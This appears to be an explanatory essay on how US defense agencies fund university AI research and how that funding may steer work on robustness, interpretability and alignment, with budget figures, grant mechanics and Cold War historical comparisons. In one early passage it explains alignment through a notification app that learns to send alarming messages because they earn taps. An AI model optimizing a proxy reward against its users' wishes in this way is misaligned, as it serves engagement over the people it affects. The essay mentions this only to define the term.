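# How defense research funding shapes academic work on AI safety and alignment

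## How do defense agencies fund university research?

Defense research funding is money that a country's military spends on new knowledge and technology, and some of it goes to universities. In the United States, the current system took shape after the Second World War, and academic computer science developed within it. The agency now called DARPA was funding AI research at MIT and Stanford in the 1960s, long before there was an AI industry. Military agencies today pay professors and their graduate students to work on AI systems that resist tampering, explain their outputs and stay under human control. This work overlaps a good deal with what civilian researchers call AI safety.

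In the United States, the Department of Defense (DoD) funds university research. It has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since an executive order of September 5, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), and the newer name appears on most of its 2026 documents.

### What the researchers work on

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when conditions change. If a spam filter catches "free money" but misses "fr3e m0ney", researchers would call this a failure of adversarial robustness because the spammer changed the spelling on purpose. A military example might be a paint pattern that makes a drone's camera misidentify a tank as a bus.

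Interpretability is the study of how a model produces its outputs. Explainable AI has the more practical aim of giving users reasons they can act on. If a bank's software turns down a mortgage application, for example, an explanation might tell the applicant that her debts are too high for her income. An engineer doing interpretability would trace the refusal through the model's internal calculations, and might find that the model relied mostly on her postcode.

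Reinforcement learning means training a system by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. For example, a phone app can learn when to send notifications and how to word them by trying different times and wordings, counting the taps, and doing more of whatever got tapped.

The same app illustrates alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals or values it is meant to pursue. If alarming messages get the most taps, the app will learn to send them. Its users never wanted this, though the company that sells the advertising may not mind. People disagree about whose goals should count, and they disagree more sharply when the system belongs to an army.

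### Who pays

The best-known agency is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The government created it four months after the launch of Sputnik in 1957, as a former program manager recounts in the essay collection *The DARPA Model*. DARPA is not part of any armed service and runs no laboratories. Its staff design research programs, each with a technical goal and an end date, and pay outside teams, known as "performers", to carry them out. A performer can be a university, a company or a laboratory.

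The Army, Navy and Air Force each have an office that funds university science in smaller and steadier amounts. The Army Research Office (ARO) makes grants to outside researchers. It is part of the Army Research Laboratory (ARL), which also employs its own scientists. *Army Research Lab Demos AI & Soldier-Autonomous Teaming* (Vance, 2026) describes the laboratory's work on getting soldiers and robots to operate together. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR) does similar work within the Air Force Research Laboratory. The Air Force requested $302.7 million in fiscal year 2026 for its main basic research budget line, which funds work in universities, companies and government laboratories, according to HigherGov's *Defense Research Sciences*.

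The Office of Naval Research (ONR), founded in 1946, funds a broader range of work, from basic research to demonstrations at sea. Its current strategy lists AI and autonomy among 11 focus areas, and includes machine learning, "adversarial AI" and the testing of autonomous systems under that heading (Office of Naval Research, 2026). Its chief, Rachel Riley, wants the office to concentrate on "Only ONR" problems, which are distinctly naval, have a large potential benefit, and would not be solved in time by anyone else. The office applies this test loosely to basic research because commercial investors seldom fund it.

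The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) is modeled on DARPA but serves the intelligence agencies and answers to the Director of National Intelligence, outside the DoD. It has started about 90 programs, according to IARPA's *Our Programs*. One of them, Babel, began in 2011 and built speech recognition that engineers could adapt quickly to neglected languages such as Pashto. Much of this work reached the open literature, and IARPA's *About Us* credits its language programs with more than 650 publications. The agency's recent direction may leave less room for university laboratories. In April 2026 it released five AI programs that it tied directly to mission needs (IARPA, 2026), and Executive Gov reported that its director, Russell Miller, is focusing on commercial innovation.

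### Budget categories 6.1 to 6.3

Pentagon budget officials classify research by how close it is to practical use. Category 6.1, basic research, covers work that seeks general knowledge without a product in mind. Category 6.2, applied research, is work that applies knowledge to a military need. Category 6.3, advanced technology development, covers building and testing new technology. A theorem about how much tampering can change an image classifier's answer would be 6.1 work, a method for protecting drone cameras would be 6.2, and a field trial of a protected drone would be 6.3. People have long disputed whether 6.1 research is as free of military purpose as this classification suggests. Most campus research falls under 6.1 and 6.2, though companies and the military's own laboratories also receive money from both categories.

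The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the official list of its research and development budget lines.

| Category | FY2025, actual | FY2026, total | FY2027, request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 Basic research | 2.68 | 2.40 | 2.14 |
| 6.2 Applied research | 6.23 | 7.94 | 6.09 |
| 6.3 Advanced technology development | 9.75 | 17.48 | 17.44 |
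| All research, development, test and evaluation | 143.35 | 210.39 | 343.69 |

Basic research made up only 1.9% of this total in fiscal year 2025 and would make up 0.6% under the 2027 request, because the total has grown sharply while basic research has shrunk. The University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request* (2026) puts the latest cut to basic research at $207 million. The cut is $257 million if the extra money that Congress supplied for 2026 through a separate law is included.

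DARPA funds relatively little basic research, despite its reputation. Of its $4.79 billion in fiscal year 2026, about $358 million is for basic research (6.1). Nearly all the rest is split roughly equally between applied research (6.2) and advanced technology development (6.3).

When a budget line falls to zero, it does not always mean that the research has ended. The Army had $17.0 million in 2026 for a line named "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Basic Research", and it requested nothing for that line for 2027. The Army may be ending the work or only moving it to another line. DARPA's "Defense Research Sciences" line, for instance, fell from $280 million in 2025 to zero in 2026, but a new line called "Emerging Opportunities" appeared that year and DARPA's total for basic research barely changed.

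### One program from idea to delivery

A computer scientist who thinks that cameras on military drones are too easy to fool might join DARPA as a program manager to work on the problem. Program managers serve limited terms, and the agency has to replace about a fifth of them each year. In return, they get unusual freedom. In *The DARPA Model*, a former manager describes starting work on "the ideas I wanted to pursue" within three weeks of his interview with the director.

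A DARPA program manager first has to win support for her idea inside the agency. Staff test proposed programs against a list of questions drawn up by George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977. The list, in DARPA's *The Heilmeier Catechism*, starts with what you are trying to do, in plain language, then covers how it is done today, what is new in your approach, who cares, what the risks are and what it will cost. Her office director coaches her, and the agency director makes the decision. It is harder to say how many program ideas begin with the manager. A chapter of *The DARPA Model* on the creation of new programs notes that most studies of the agency never looked specifically at where the ideas came from.

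Once a program manager has approval, DARPA publishes a solicitation, usually a Broad Agency Announcement (BAA). DARPA (2023) describes the procedure in a guide for its own staff. The announcement for a single program generally gives technical goals and the metrics and thresholds DARPA will use to judge progress. For example, it might specify how often a classifier must still be right after an attacker has altered the scene. It leaves the choice of method to researchers, who get at least 45 days to respond. Around the same time, DARPA may hold a Proposers Day, where the manager explains the program's goals and university groups can find companies to team up with.

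Many solicitations also invite a short abstract, and the manager has 30 days to respond by encouraging or discouraging a full proposal. A discouraged professor can usually still apply, but few would bother because a DARPA proposal takes so much work. In these conversations, DARPA bars the manager from replacing the professor's ideas with her own or passing along a rival's. Her influence comes mainly from having written the goals.

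DARPA then selects among the proposals. Another former manager reports in *The DARPA Model* that submissions typically totaled five or ten times what the program could afford. For larger awards, at least three reviewers read each proposal, and all of them must be government personnel. Outside experts can advise on the parts that match their expertise. Reviewers judge scientific and technical merit, relevance to DARPA's mission, and whether the costs are realistic. They need not compare proposals with one another, because each team may be attempting something different.

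A DARPA program manager normally reads all the proposals herself and decides which to recommend. She can override a reviewer who disagrees with her if she writes down why. Her office director then checks that the process was sound and that her choices fit DARPA's needs. But a manager on loan from a university takes no part in reviewing that university's proposals or running its award.

The winning university negotiates an agreement with the agency. This may be a grant, which leaves the researchers fairly free; a cooperative agreement, under which agency staff take part in the work; a procurement contract, which lists what the university must deliver; or an "other transaction", a flexible agreement exempt from many of the usual purchasing rules.

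A typical program runs for three to five years, in phases. The teams send in regular reports and meet each other and the manager a few times a year. Often a separate group tests what they have built against the metrics in the solicitation. At the end of a phase, the manager can continue a team, change its task or drop it, which makes planning difficult for a professor who has just taken on a doctoral student for five years. The university usually delivers reports, software and data, depending on the agreement. Meanwhile, the manager looks for someone in the armed forces who will adopt the result.

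### How a civilian grant differs

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main civilian funder of academic computer science in the United States. In a classic NSF grant, the professor picks a question that she finds interesting and can persuade her colleagues is interesting, such as why image classifiers fail on altered pictures. Outside scientists, mostly other professors, review the proposal, and a panel rates it against competing proposals. DARPA has no standing panels of this kind and no percentile cutoffs, according to *Responding to a DARPA BAA*, a commercial guide for applicants from Granted AI.

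Panels of professors tend to favor work that resembles what their field already respects, and an unusual idea has to convince several of them. At DARPA, it needs only a program manager who believes in it and a director who agrees. But if the program manager has misjudged the problem, a dozen good laboratories may spend four years on it without any outside panel having been able to object.

The difference between NSF and defense funding is easy to exaggerate. NSF program officers can depart from a panel's ranking, and the NSF publishes many solicitations on themes it chooses. Not every defense grant works like a DARPA program, either. ARO, ONR and AFOSR keep general announcements open for long periods, and professors can submit their own ideas at any time. They usually talk to the program officer first, and a proposal on a topic that doesn't interest the officer will probably fail. But they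 still start from their own questions, so an ordinary grant from one of these offices can feel much closer to an NSF grant than to a DARPA one.

### Awards that last longer

The Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) has funded research teams from several universities since 1985. Officials at the Army Research Office, the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research choose the topics. In the 2026 round, researchers submitted 451 short white papers, 74 full proposals went forward, and 20 teams from 57 institutions won awards (Newsroom America, *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams*, 2026). The average award is $7.5 million over five years, or $1.5 million a year shared across the team, and depends on satisfactory progress and available funds.

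Other awards support individual researchers. ONR's Young Investigator Program typically gives early-career professors $750,000 over three years, according to the Office of Naval Research's *2026 Young Investigators*, and the DoD's Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship supports established professors for five years. ONR has also announced a fellowship that will bring five newly tenured professors into the office for a year, with a stipend of $150,000 each. One purpose is to create "advocates on campus" for the Navy, according to DVIDS's *Chief of Naval Research Announces Prestigious New Fellowship Program*, a military press release. The three service offices also expect to award a total of about $28 million for equipment in fiscal year 2027, according to NJIT's notice to faculty, *Defense University Research Instrumentation Program (DURIP)*.

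Collaborative alliances are multi-year partnerships between the Army Research Laboratory and a group of universities and companies. The laboratory's scientists work on the same problems as the professors, so an alliance is more like a joint project than a grant. Centers on campus bring researchers and the military into closer contact. At the Air Force–MIT AI Accelerator, which opened in 2019, Air Force personnel work in Cambridge alongside MIT faculty and students, as well as staff from Lincoln Laboratory, the defense research center that MIT runs for the government. Professors there work near potential military users, whom a DARPA-funded researcher might meet only twice a year.

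These arrangements outlast any one program manager, but they depend on the annual budget. For 2027, the Department of War has requested $63 million for the budget line that covers the Army's share of MURI and similar university awards, compared with $105 million in 2026. It has requested $54 million for the Army's university and industry research centers, compared with $72 million in 2026. The request includes no funding under the name of the Army's Cyber Collaborative Research Alliance, which had $5.5 million in 2026.

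## How much academic AI safety research does defense money pay for?

Nobody knows, because the official statistics have no category for AI safety, or even for AI. The closest category is computer science, which also includes databases, networks and supercomputers. American universities spent $2.6 billion of federal money on computer science research and development in fiscal year 2024. The DoD supplied 44% of it and the NSF 35%, according to *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form*, from the NSF's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES).

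The same office publishes another set of figures for the same year, in which the DoD's share is 20% and the NSF's is 60%. People can therefore cite official figures to argue either that the military dominates academic computer science or that it is a minor funder.

### Two official counts

The 44% figure comes from universities, which report their research spending to NCSES each year by field and funding source. The 20% figure comes from federal agencies, which report how much they committed to university research that year. NCSES lists these commitments in *Federal obligations for research performed at higher education institutions*.

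| Federal money for university computer science, FY2024 | Universities' count, $ million | Agencies' count, research only, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | 1,151 (44%) | 294 (20%) |
| National Science Foundation | 910 (35%) | 866 (60%) |
| Health and Human Services | 214 (8%) | 116 (8%) |
| All other agencies | 322 (12%) | 160 (11%) |
| Total | 2,597 | 1,437 |

The two NSF figures nearly match, but the DoD figures differ by a factor of almost four. The gap is similar across all fields, with universities reporting that they spent $10.2 billion of DoD money and the DoD reporting that it committed $2.3 billion to university research.

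Part of the gap exists because the agencies' figure leaves out development. NCSES's *Federal obligations for experimental development performed at higher education institutions* lists $287 million for development in computer science from all agencies together. Even if all of that came from the DoD, the department's total would be $581 million, about half of what the universities reported.

Subcontracts probably account for some of the rest. If DARPA hires a defense company, and the company pays a professor to attack its image classifier, DARPA may well record the whole sum as a payment to industry. The university should still report its part as DoD money, because NCSES's *FY 2025 HERD Standard Form Questionnaire* calls for the original source of funds where possible. Timing also matters, because an agency can commit money in one year that a university spends over the next five.

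The field labels also make AI research hard to count. The Air Force classed $535 million of its university research as engineering and only $1.7 million as computer science. Its research office supports a good deal of machine learning, so some of that work is presumably in the engineering total. DARPA classed $169 million as computer science, more than half of the DoD's $294 million total for that field.

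The way universities label their research spending can be just as odd. The University of California, Berkeley, has one of the world's leading AI faculties, yet it reported $2.7 million of federal spending on computer science, compared with $15.5 million at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette. Berkeley's computer scientists share a department with its electrical engineers, and the university reported $102 million under engineering, which probably includes much of its AI research.

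This could raise the DoD's true share of AI research. In electrical engineering, the DoD supplied 60% of the federal money that universities spent in 2024, and the NSF 18%. In mathematics and statistics, which include some of the theory behind machine learning, the DoD supplied 28% and the NSF 37%.

### Military laboratories on campus

A stronger reason to think that 44% is too high for research by professors and their students is that it may include work at University Affiliated Research Centers (UARCs). A UARC is a nonprofit laboratory, usually part of a university, that works for the DoD over the long term and can hold classified information. The work of a UARC engineer who writes software for a missile defense radar may count as academic computer science, just as a doctoral student's research on why neural networks fail does.

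The largest is the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, which spent $2.55 billion on research and development in 2024, according to a footnote in NCSES's *Thirty institutions reporting the largest R&D expenditures*. Johns Hopkins also reported the most federal computer science spending of any university, at $292 million, followed by Georgia Tech ($203 million), the University of Texas at Austin ($139 million) and Carnegie Mellon ($134 million), according to NCSES's figures for individual universities. MIT reported $61 million and Stanford $15 million.

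Johns Hopkins, Georgia Tech, Texas and Penn State all have large UARCs, and together they reported $732 million of federal computer science money. NCSES does not split this between the laboratories and the ordinary departments. Even if all of it came from the DoD, the DoD would still have supplied at least 22% of the federal money for computer science at other universities. That assumption certainly overstates the DoD's share at the four, because Texas runs a national supercomputing center for the NSF.

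So the DoD's share of computer science as a whole on an ordinary campus is likely between 22% and 44%. Its share of AI safety could be higher or lower, depending on how much the DoD favors the subject compared with others, such as computer networks.

The UARCs could help explain why the two official counts disagree if they do a lot of development, which the agencies' research figure omits. Their classification doesn't explain the disagreement, because NCSES includes them under higher education in both counts.

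### How cuts at the NSF change the balance

The Trump administration asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget for fiscal year 2026 by 56.9%, from $9.1 billion to $3.9 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Congress instead passed a regular budget that cut the NSF by $310 million and raised research funding at the DoD by $4.9 billion, each a change of about 3%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. Very little of the DoD's increase could have reached professors, because it covers the whole department, including weapons development. The DoD's budget for basic research fell that year.

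The NSF then gave out its money slowly. By mid-September 2026, two weeks before the end of the fiscal year, it had made 6,200 awards worth $6.3 billion. At the same point in 2025 it had made 8,600 awards worth $8.1 billion, and in each of the four years before that it had made more than 10,000. Quinn (2026), in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*, took these numbers from Grant Witness, which tracks federal grants. The NSF does not have to return the money it didn't spend in 2026, so some of the missing awards may only be late. Scott Delaney, a co-founder of Grant Witness, thought the agency had in effect stopped making grants for the year.

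The value of NSF awards was down by about 22%. If the NSF's support for university computer science fell by the same proportion from its 2024 level, and support from every other agency, including the DoD, stayed the same, the DoD's share of federal money would rise from 44% to roughly 48%. Under the 56.9% cut that Congress rejected, it would have risen to roughly 55%.

These changes take time to show up in spending because a university typically spends a grant over several years. Defense funding may also fall. NCSES's *Federal R&D Obligations Increased 4.4% in FY 2024* lists the DoD and the NSF among the agencies that expected to commit less to research and development in 2025 than in 2024. The administration also wants a further cut to the DoD's basic research in 2027.

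The University of Texas at Austin conducted $182 million of NSF-funded research in fiscal year 2025, more than any other university in the country. It did more than twice as much for the DoD, at $393 million, according to UT News' *UT Holds No. 1 Ranking for Research Funded by National Science Foundation* (2026). The DoD total covers all fields, including a center for military microelectronics and a UARC whose sonar is aboard every US Navy submarine.

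Penn State (2026) announced that its DoD funding rose by $43.8 million in the fiscal year that ended in 2026, and that its total research spending reached a record $1.48 billion. But the growth came from the university's Applied Research Laboratory, a UARC that does mostly military work. The laboratory's funding rose by $48.2 million while the university's total rose by only $32.2 million, so research spending in the rest of the university must have fallen by about $16 million.

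### Who else pays

Federal agencies are the largest source of money for university computer science. Universities spent almost $4 billion from all sources on computer science R&D in 2024, according to NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*. The DoD supplied 29% of this total and the NSF 23%. The universities put in $857 million of their own money, and businesses supplied $188 million. Nonprofit organizations supplied $110 million, less than a tenth of what the DoD did.

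The funders that set out to support AI safety by name are mostly small next to these totals:

- Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for technical safety research in early 2025 and expected to spend about $40 million.
- Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, announced $10 million for research on the science of AI safety in the same year.
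- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, opened its Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from a group of public, charitable and corporate backers.
- The NSF announced a $20 million program on "safe learning-enabled systems" in 2023, and paid for it partly with Open Philanthropy's money.

The first three total roughly $70 million, spread over several years and open to applicants outside universities. The DoD would match that sum in a single year if 6% of its $1.15 billion for university computer science went to work that a safety researcher would recognize as relevant. There is no official figure for the actual share, but 6% does not seem like a lot, since defense agencies routinely fund research on robustness, verification and human control of autonomous systems.

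This comparison counts a dollar for proving that a drone's software will keep it within its flight limits the same as a dollar for studying whether a language model deceives its users, and some safety researchers would object to that. If AI safety is defined narrowly, centered on the alignment of very capable systems, philanthropy probably pays for much more of the academic work than the DoD does. If it includes any research on making AI systems reliable and secure, the DoD probably pays for more. Much of the disagreement about how far the field depends on the military comes from this difference in definition.

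Company support is harder to measure, partly because gifts of computing time may never appear in a university's research accounts. Companies offer fellowships to doctoral students and give laboratories free computing time and early access to models, which may be worth more to an alignment researcher than a small grant.

### Counting papers

Another approach is to start with publications and trace their funding. *A Quantitative Assessment of Department of Defense S&T Publication Collaborations* (Probasco and Toney, 2024), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, is the best-known attempt to map the DoD's published research. Probasco and Toney searched OpenAlex, an open database of academic literature, for papers from 2000 to 2021 with at least one author who worked at a DoD organization or at a research center working mainly for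 the DoD. They found 136,008, less than 1% of the papers in the database that list an author.

OpenAlex lists many institutions under several names, such as "NRL" and "U.S. NRL" for the Naval Research Laboratory. Probasco and Toney cleaned up the 200 most common institutions by hand, which left them with 100,158 papers. In 31% of these, someone from outside the DoD's network was a co-author, and 83% of those collaborations included an academic. Professors or students therefore worked with military researchers on about 26,000 papers in 22 years.

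Five of the ten universities that appear most often host a DoD research center. MIT appears most often, followed by the University of Maryland and the University of Washington. Probasco and Toney suggest that having a center makes it easier for the rest of a university to work with the DoD, though strong engineering schools might attract both the centers and the collaborations.

These numbers count papers with at least one author who works for the DoD. If a Stanford professor uses a Navy grant to write a paper with her students, it isn't counted, because none of them works for the DoD. Probasco and Toney left such papers out on purpose, since researchers report their funding inconsistently and OpenAlex has little information about grants. The papers they included cover every subject, and military medical institutions were the second most common source, after the Air Force. So the study doesn't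 show how many AI papers the DoD funded, let alone how many safety papers.

Deciding which authors to count was also difficult. The Stevens Institute of Technology runs a research center for the DoD, but a search for Stevens returned more than 10,000 papers, and the center's director could tie only about 400 of them to its work. Probasco and Toney excluded all Stevens papers but kept those from the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins, even though some of the laboratory's research is for NASA.

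### Why acknowledgments mislead

Authors thank their funders in a paper's acknowledgments, so that is the natural place to check who paid for it. Two well-known papers show how much acknowledgments can reveal, but two papers are too few to estimate defense money's share of the field's funding.

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley published "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", an early and influential alignment paper in which a robot has to work out what a person wants. They acknowledged support from DARPA and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and Hadfield-Menell had an NSF fellowship. The DARPA money came from a program on tools for scientific discovery, so the combined budgets of DARPA's AI safety programs would not include it.

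A year later, David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues at MIT introduced Network Dissection, a method for finding which visual concepts the individual units of a neural network respond to. Co-author Aude Oliva held a Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship from the DoD. The team also acknowledged the NSF, Toyota, Google and Amazon, and Zhou had a fellowship from Facebook.

Network Dissection acknowledges funding from both the DoD and Toyota but doesn't give amounts. The DoD might have paid for a large part of the work or for a few weeks of one professor's summer salary. In either case, a researcher who marks each paper yes or no would have to count it as defense-funded, and by the same rule as Toyota-funded.

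This kind of mixture is normal. A doctoral student might spend three years on an interpretability project, paid by the university in the first year and by an NSF grant in the second. In the third, when the NSF money has run out, she might move to her supervisor's Navy grant and run all her experiments on computers her laboratory bought with an Army equipment award. Her research question need not change. She will probably thank all of these funders in one sentence of her paper.

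Professors also have a reason to thank funders whose grants are only loosely connected to a paper. They have to show each funder what its money produced, and such a paper still looks good in the annual report. This tends to make every funder's contribution seem larger than it was.

Papers also leave out funding in other ways. Authors sometimes forget to list a grant, or give an award number without the agency's name. A team working under a subcontract may thank only the company that paid it, not the agency that funded the company. A paper that credits the NSF's program on safe learning-enabled systems may have received part of its funding from a philanthropist. Co-authors at companies rarely mention their salaries, although about 40% of papers at leading AI conferences have at least one industry author, according to figures that Probasco and Toney cite.

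Even a careful count of acknowledgments would therefore show only how often defense agencies had some part in safety research. Finding out how much of it they paid for would require matching universities' payroll and purchasing records to individual papers.

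## Does military money change which problems researchers choose?

Even if someone matched the payroll records to the papers, the records would not show what researchers would have studied without military money. For example, if the Navy had paid for a third of one professor's work on image classifiers, she might have done the same work with NSF money, or she might have spent those years on medical scans.

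Military money probably changes what researchers as a group work on. There is much weaker evidence that it often gets established professors to switch subjects. An economist who measured this in medical research found that getting scientists to switch takes a lot of money.

When a defense agency starts a program and papers on its topic multiply, there are at least four possible reasons. The agency may have steered researchers toward a problem they would otherwise have left alone. It may have selected people who already wanted to work on the problem and could now hire more students and publish more. Researchers or officials may have relabeled existing work in military terms without changing it. Training is the slowest route, in which doctoral students learn the problems and methods of whichever project pays them, and some later teach these to their own students.

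All four can happen within one grant. Relabeling changes only the paperwork, but selection and training can change a whole field even if no professor changes her mind about which problems to study.

### Physics in the Cold War

Historians have argued about this since 1987, when Paul Forman published "Behind Quantum Electronics", an article on American physics from 1940 to 1960. The military supplied 96% of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954, according to figures from Forman that Kaiser (2020) cites in *Cold War Classroom*, a set of lecture slides for MIT students.

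Forman argued that this money had turned physicists toward devices and techniques that the armed forces could use, and away from deeper questions about nature. He thought they were mistaken in believing that they still chose their own problems. His main example was the physics behind masers and lasers. Charles Townes built the first maser, which amplifies microwaves, in a Columbia University laboratory that the armed services paid for. The Office of Naval Research later asked him to organize a conference on the uses of such technology.

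Daniel Kevles, another historian of physics, replied that there was no purer physics for the money to distort. He argued that physics is whatever physicists do at a given time, and that nobody can identify what they would have produced without the Cold War. His *Cold war and hot physics* described a field that flourished under defense patronage and became more varied. Particle physics grew along with the branches that mattered directly to national security, such as microelectronics.

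A later article, *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006), draws on the private papers of physicists in the fields that Forman's supporters cite most often. It reports that the physicists who worked on military devices were also pursuing fundamental questions at the time. This is good evidence against the idea that devices simply crowded out deeper work, but it is less informative about physicists who never got funding or who left the field.

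Kevles was right that nobody can know what physics untouched by military money would have looked like, but a different funder could still have led the field in a different direction, even if it had no natural course. Showing that money redirected a field requires only a comparison with work under other funders, without the assumption of a correct direction that the word "distortion" implies. Physics offered little for such a comparison because 98% of the money came from one source. AI researchers today can also get money from the NSF, companies and philanthropists, so in principle the question is easier to answer for them.

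The Cold War also changed how students learned physics. Officials worried about the supply of "scientific manpower", a term Kaiser discusses in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture. He has argued that as classes grew, professors teaching quantum theory spent less time on what the theory means and assigned more calculations, a change that didn't require a request from the Pentagon.

### What the Navy paid oceanographers to study

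Oceanography is a similar case, with clearer examples of what went unstudied. The Navy was the main funder of American marine research during the Cold War, and it wanted to know about the sea floor and the water that submarines travel through. In *Science on a Mission*, Oreskes (2020) used the archives of the leading oceanographic institutions to work out what difference the Navy's funding made.

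Some of the gains were large. Sharp changes in water temperature interfere with sonar, so the Navy paid oceanographers to study the layer where they occur, which almost everyone else had ignored. This work led to an influential model of how deep water circulates, as Watkins and Ohnesorge explain in a review of *Science on a Mission* (2023). Work on the Navy's practical problems in the deep sea also led to the discovery of hydrothermal vents.

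Sea life got much less attention. In 1965 the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich proposed to study giant squid from Alvin, a Navy-funded submersible. But animals were not a Navy priority, according to Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*. Later, when oceanographers wanted to track ocean warming by sending sound through the water, the public asked whether the noise would harm marine mammals. Hardly anyone had studied this. Oreskes finds the gap particularly striking because such research could have exposed harm from the Navy's equipment.

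Melbourne Briscoe, an oceanographer who later funded research at the Office of Naval Research, rejected most of her argument in a 2021 review for the journal *Oceanography*. In his experience, the office looked for the best people and let them do what they wanted, and it turned down some ideas because no funder can pay for everything. He thought the squid was a poor basis for a claim about the whole field. He also pointed out that he had funded studies of sound and marine mammals while he worked there.

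Briscoe knew many of the people in the book, so he is a good witness on whether the Navy gave orders, but a weaker one on what scientists never proposed. A biologist who expected the Navy to refuse her would not have written a proposal, so neither Briscoe nor Oreskes would have had anything to find.

Oreskes and Briscoe also disagree about relabeling. According to a popular story, oceanographers "painted their projects blue", pretending that their work had military significance to get Navy money. Oreskes thinks they painted them white, by claiming afterward that military interests had never influenced them. Briscoe remembers officials doing the relabeling. In the early 1970s he and his colleagues won Navy grants, and they later found a document in which the funding office had described the "military relevance" of their research. None of that description had been in their proposals, and he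 believes the officials made it up so they could keep funding the work.

If Briscoe is right, a historian who relied on the Navy's files would mistake paperwork for evidence that the Navy influenced which problems scientists chose. Oreskes's account implies that a historian who relied on interviews with the scientists would miss real influence.

### AI from patient money to yearly metrics

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who took charge of computing research at ARPA (now DARPA) in 1962, was an early funder of AI who asked for very little in return. He wanted computers that people could work with interactively, and he gave large sums to groups at MIT and elsewhere that he trusted to build them. He mostly funded people who already shared his enthusiasm, rather than getting researchers to switch problems, and his choices gave a few universities a lead that lasted for decades.

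Older researchers remember this period fondly. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 people who work on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The senior academics among them recalled "patient money" from DARPA, which came with no deliverables or statement of work. Researchers showed one another small demonstrations, and one interviewee said the measure of performance was astonishment that a machine could do the task at all.

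In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the DoD from paying for research without "a direct and apparent relationship" to a specific military function. Briscoe thinks it had little effect at the Office of Naval Research, where officials could write the military justification themselves. ARPA's managers seem to have taken it more seriously, even after Congress loosened the wording a year later. In the mid-1970s the agency's director, George Heilmeier, pressed AI laboratories to show what the armed forces would get for their money. It is hard to know how much of this pressure came from the law and how much from Heilmeier.

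Some AI researchers were already working to numerical targets in the 1970s. In 1971 ARPA began a five-year program on speech understanding and asked for a system that could handle connected speech from a vocabulary of 1,000 words with an error rate under 10%. A team at Carnegie Mellon met the target in 1976, but the agency still let the program end.

The Strategic Computing Initiative, which DARPA started in 1983, was far larger, at about $1 billion over ten years. It had three showcase projects: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage battles. The vehicle is a plausible case of military money influencing the choice of problem, because it gave computer vision researchers a strong reason to work on roads. At Carnegie Mellon in the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau built a neural network that could steer a van. He called it ALVINN, for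 "Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network", and the first three words were also the name of the military project. But Carnegie Mellon already had a strong robotics institute, so some of its researchers might well have worked on driverless vehicles without DARPA.

One of the 26 interviewees dated the biggest change later, to 2001, when Anthony Tether became DARPA's director. This person said that earlier grants had paid for wild ideas that might lead to a breakthrough, whereas Tether's attitude every year was "show me the metrics". Other interviewees also named two DARPA program managers, Charles Wayne and J. Allen Sears, as key players, and Gururaja and colleagues cite a tribute to Wayne that describes a shift in the agency's priorities in the mid-1980s. Tether therefore probably made an already well-established practice stricter.

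The interviewees disagreed sharply about whether the metrics did any good. Some regretted that ideas lost funding after doing badly in their first evaluations. Their main example was neural networks, which the field neglected until about 2011. Many others welcomed the change. One said that comparing results on shared benchmarks "really brought people together to exchange ideas", and others thought measurement had helped the field give up methods that people liked for their elegance but that didn't work very well.

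DARPA was not the only reason for the change. The field was growing, from 715 published authors in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022, and researchers could no longer judge each other's work by knowing each other. Statistical methods, which are easy to score, were displacing hand-written rules at about the same time. The 26 interviewees were also not a random sample, since Gururaja and colleagues chose them partly through recommendations from other interviewees, and some were recalling events from decades earlier.

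The interviews suggest an influence that a list of research topics would not show. A professor working on machine translation before Tether could continue after him, but the approaches she could keep trying changed, because an idea that needed five bad years before it worked would now fail five annual tests.

### What the calls for proposals ask for

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, looked for military influence in funding calls. They started with 46,175 calls from the US government's grants website and narrowed these to 7,187 DoD documents from 2007 to 2023. They made the collection searchable, used software to group calls that the department reissues every year, and sorted passages into 40 themes with a statistical model. Then they chose documents to read closely, including three series of basic research calls and a set of DARPA announcements that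 mention AI.

Some defense funding calls follow a pattern that researchers have called "one small problem", in which the funder praises a technique, then points out a weakness that more research could fix. In a 2021 topic for its Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative, for example, the Department of Defense praised reinforcement learning for its "dramatic success" at games such as chess and Go, then questioned whether it would work on "problems of practical interest". In a 2011 topic, it treated game theory similarly, complaining that the theory describes "emotionless geniuses" and not ordinary people.

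A safety researcher who shows that a classifier fails on slightly altered pictures may mean it as a reason not to rely on classifiers, but an official can use the same finding as a reason to fund better ones. This pattern isn't unique to the military, since almost anyone who asks for research money has to say that something works and something is missing. Widder and colleagues did not compare the DoD's funding calls with the NSF's, so their study can't show how much of the pattern is specific to the military.

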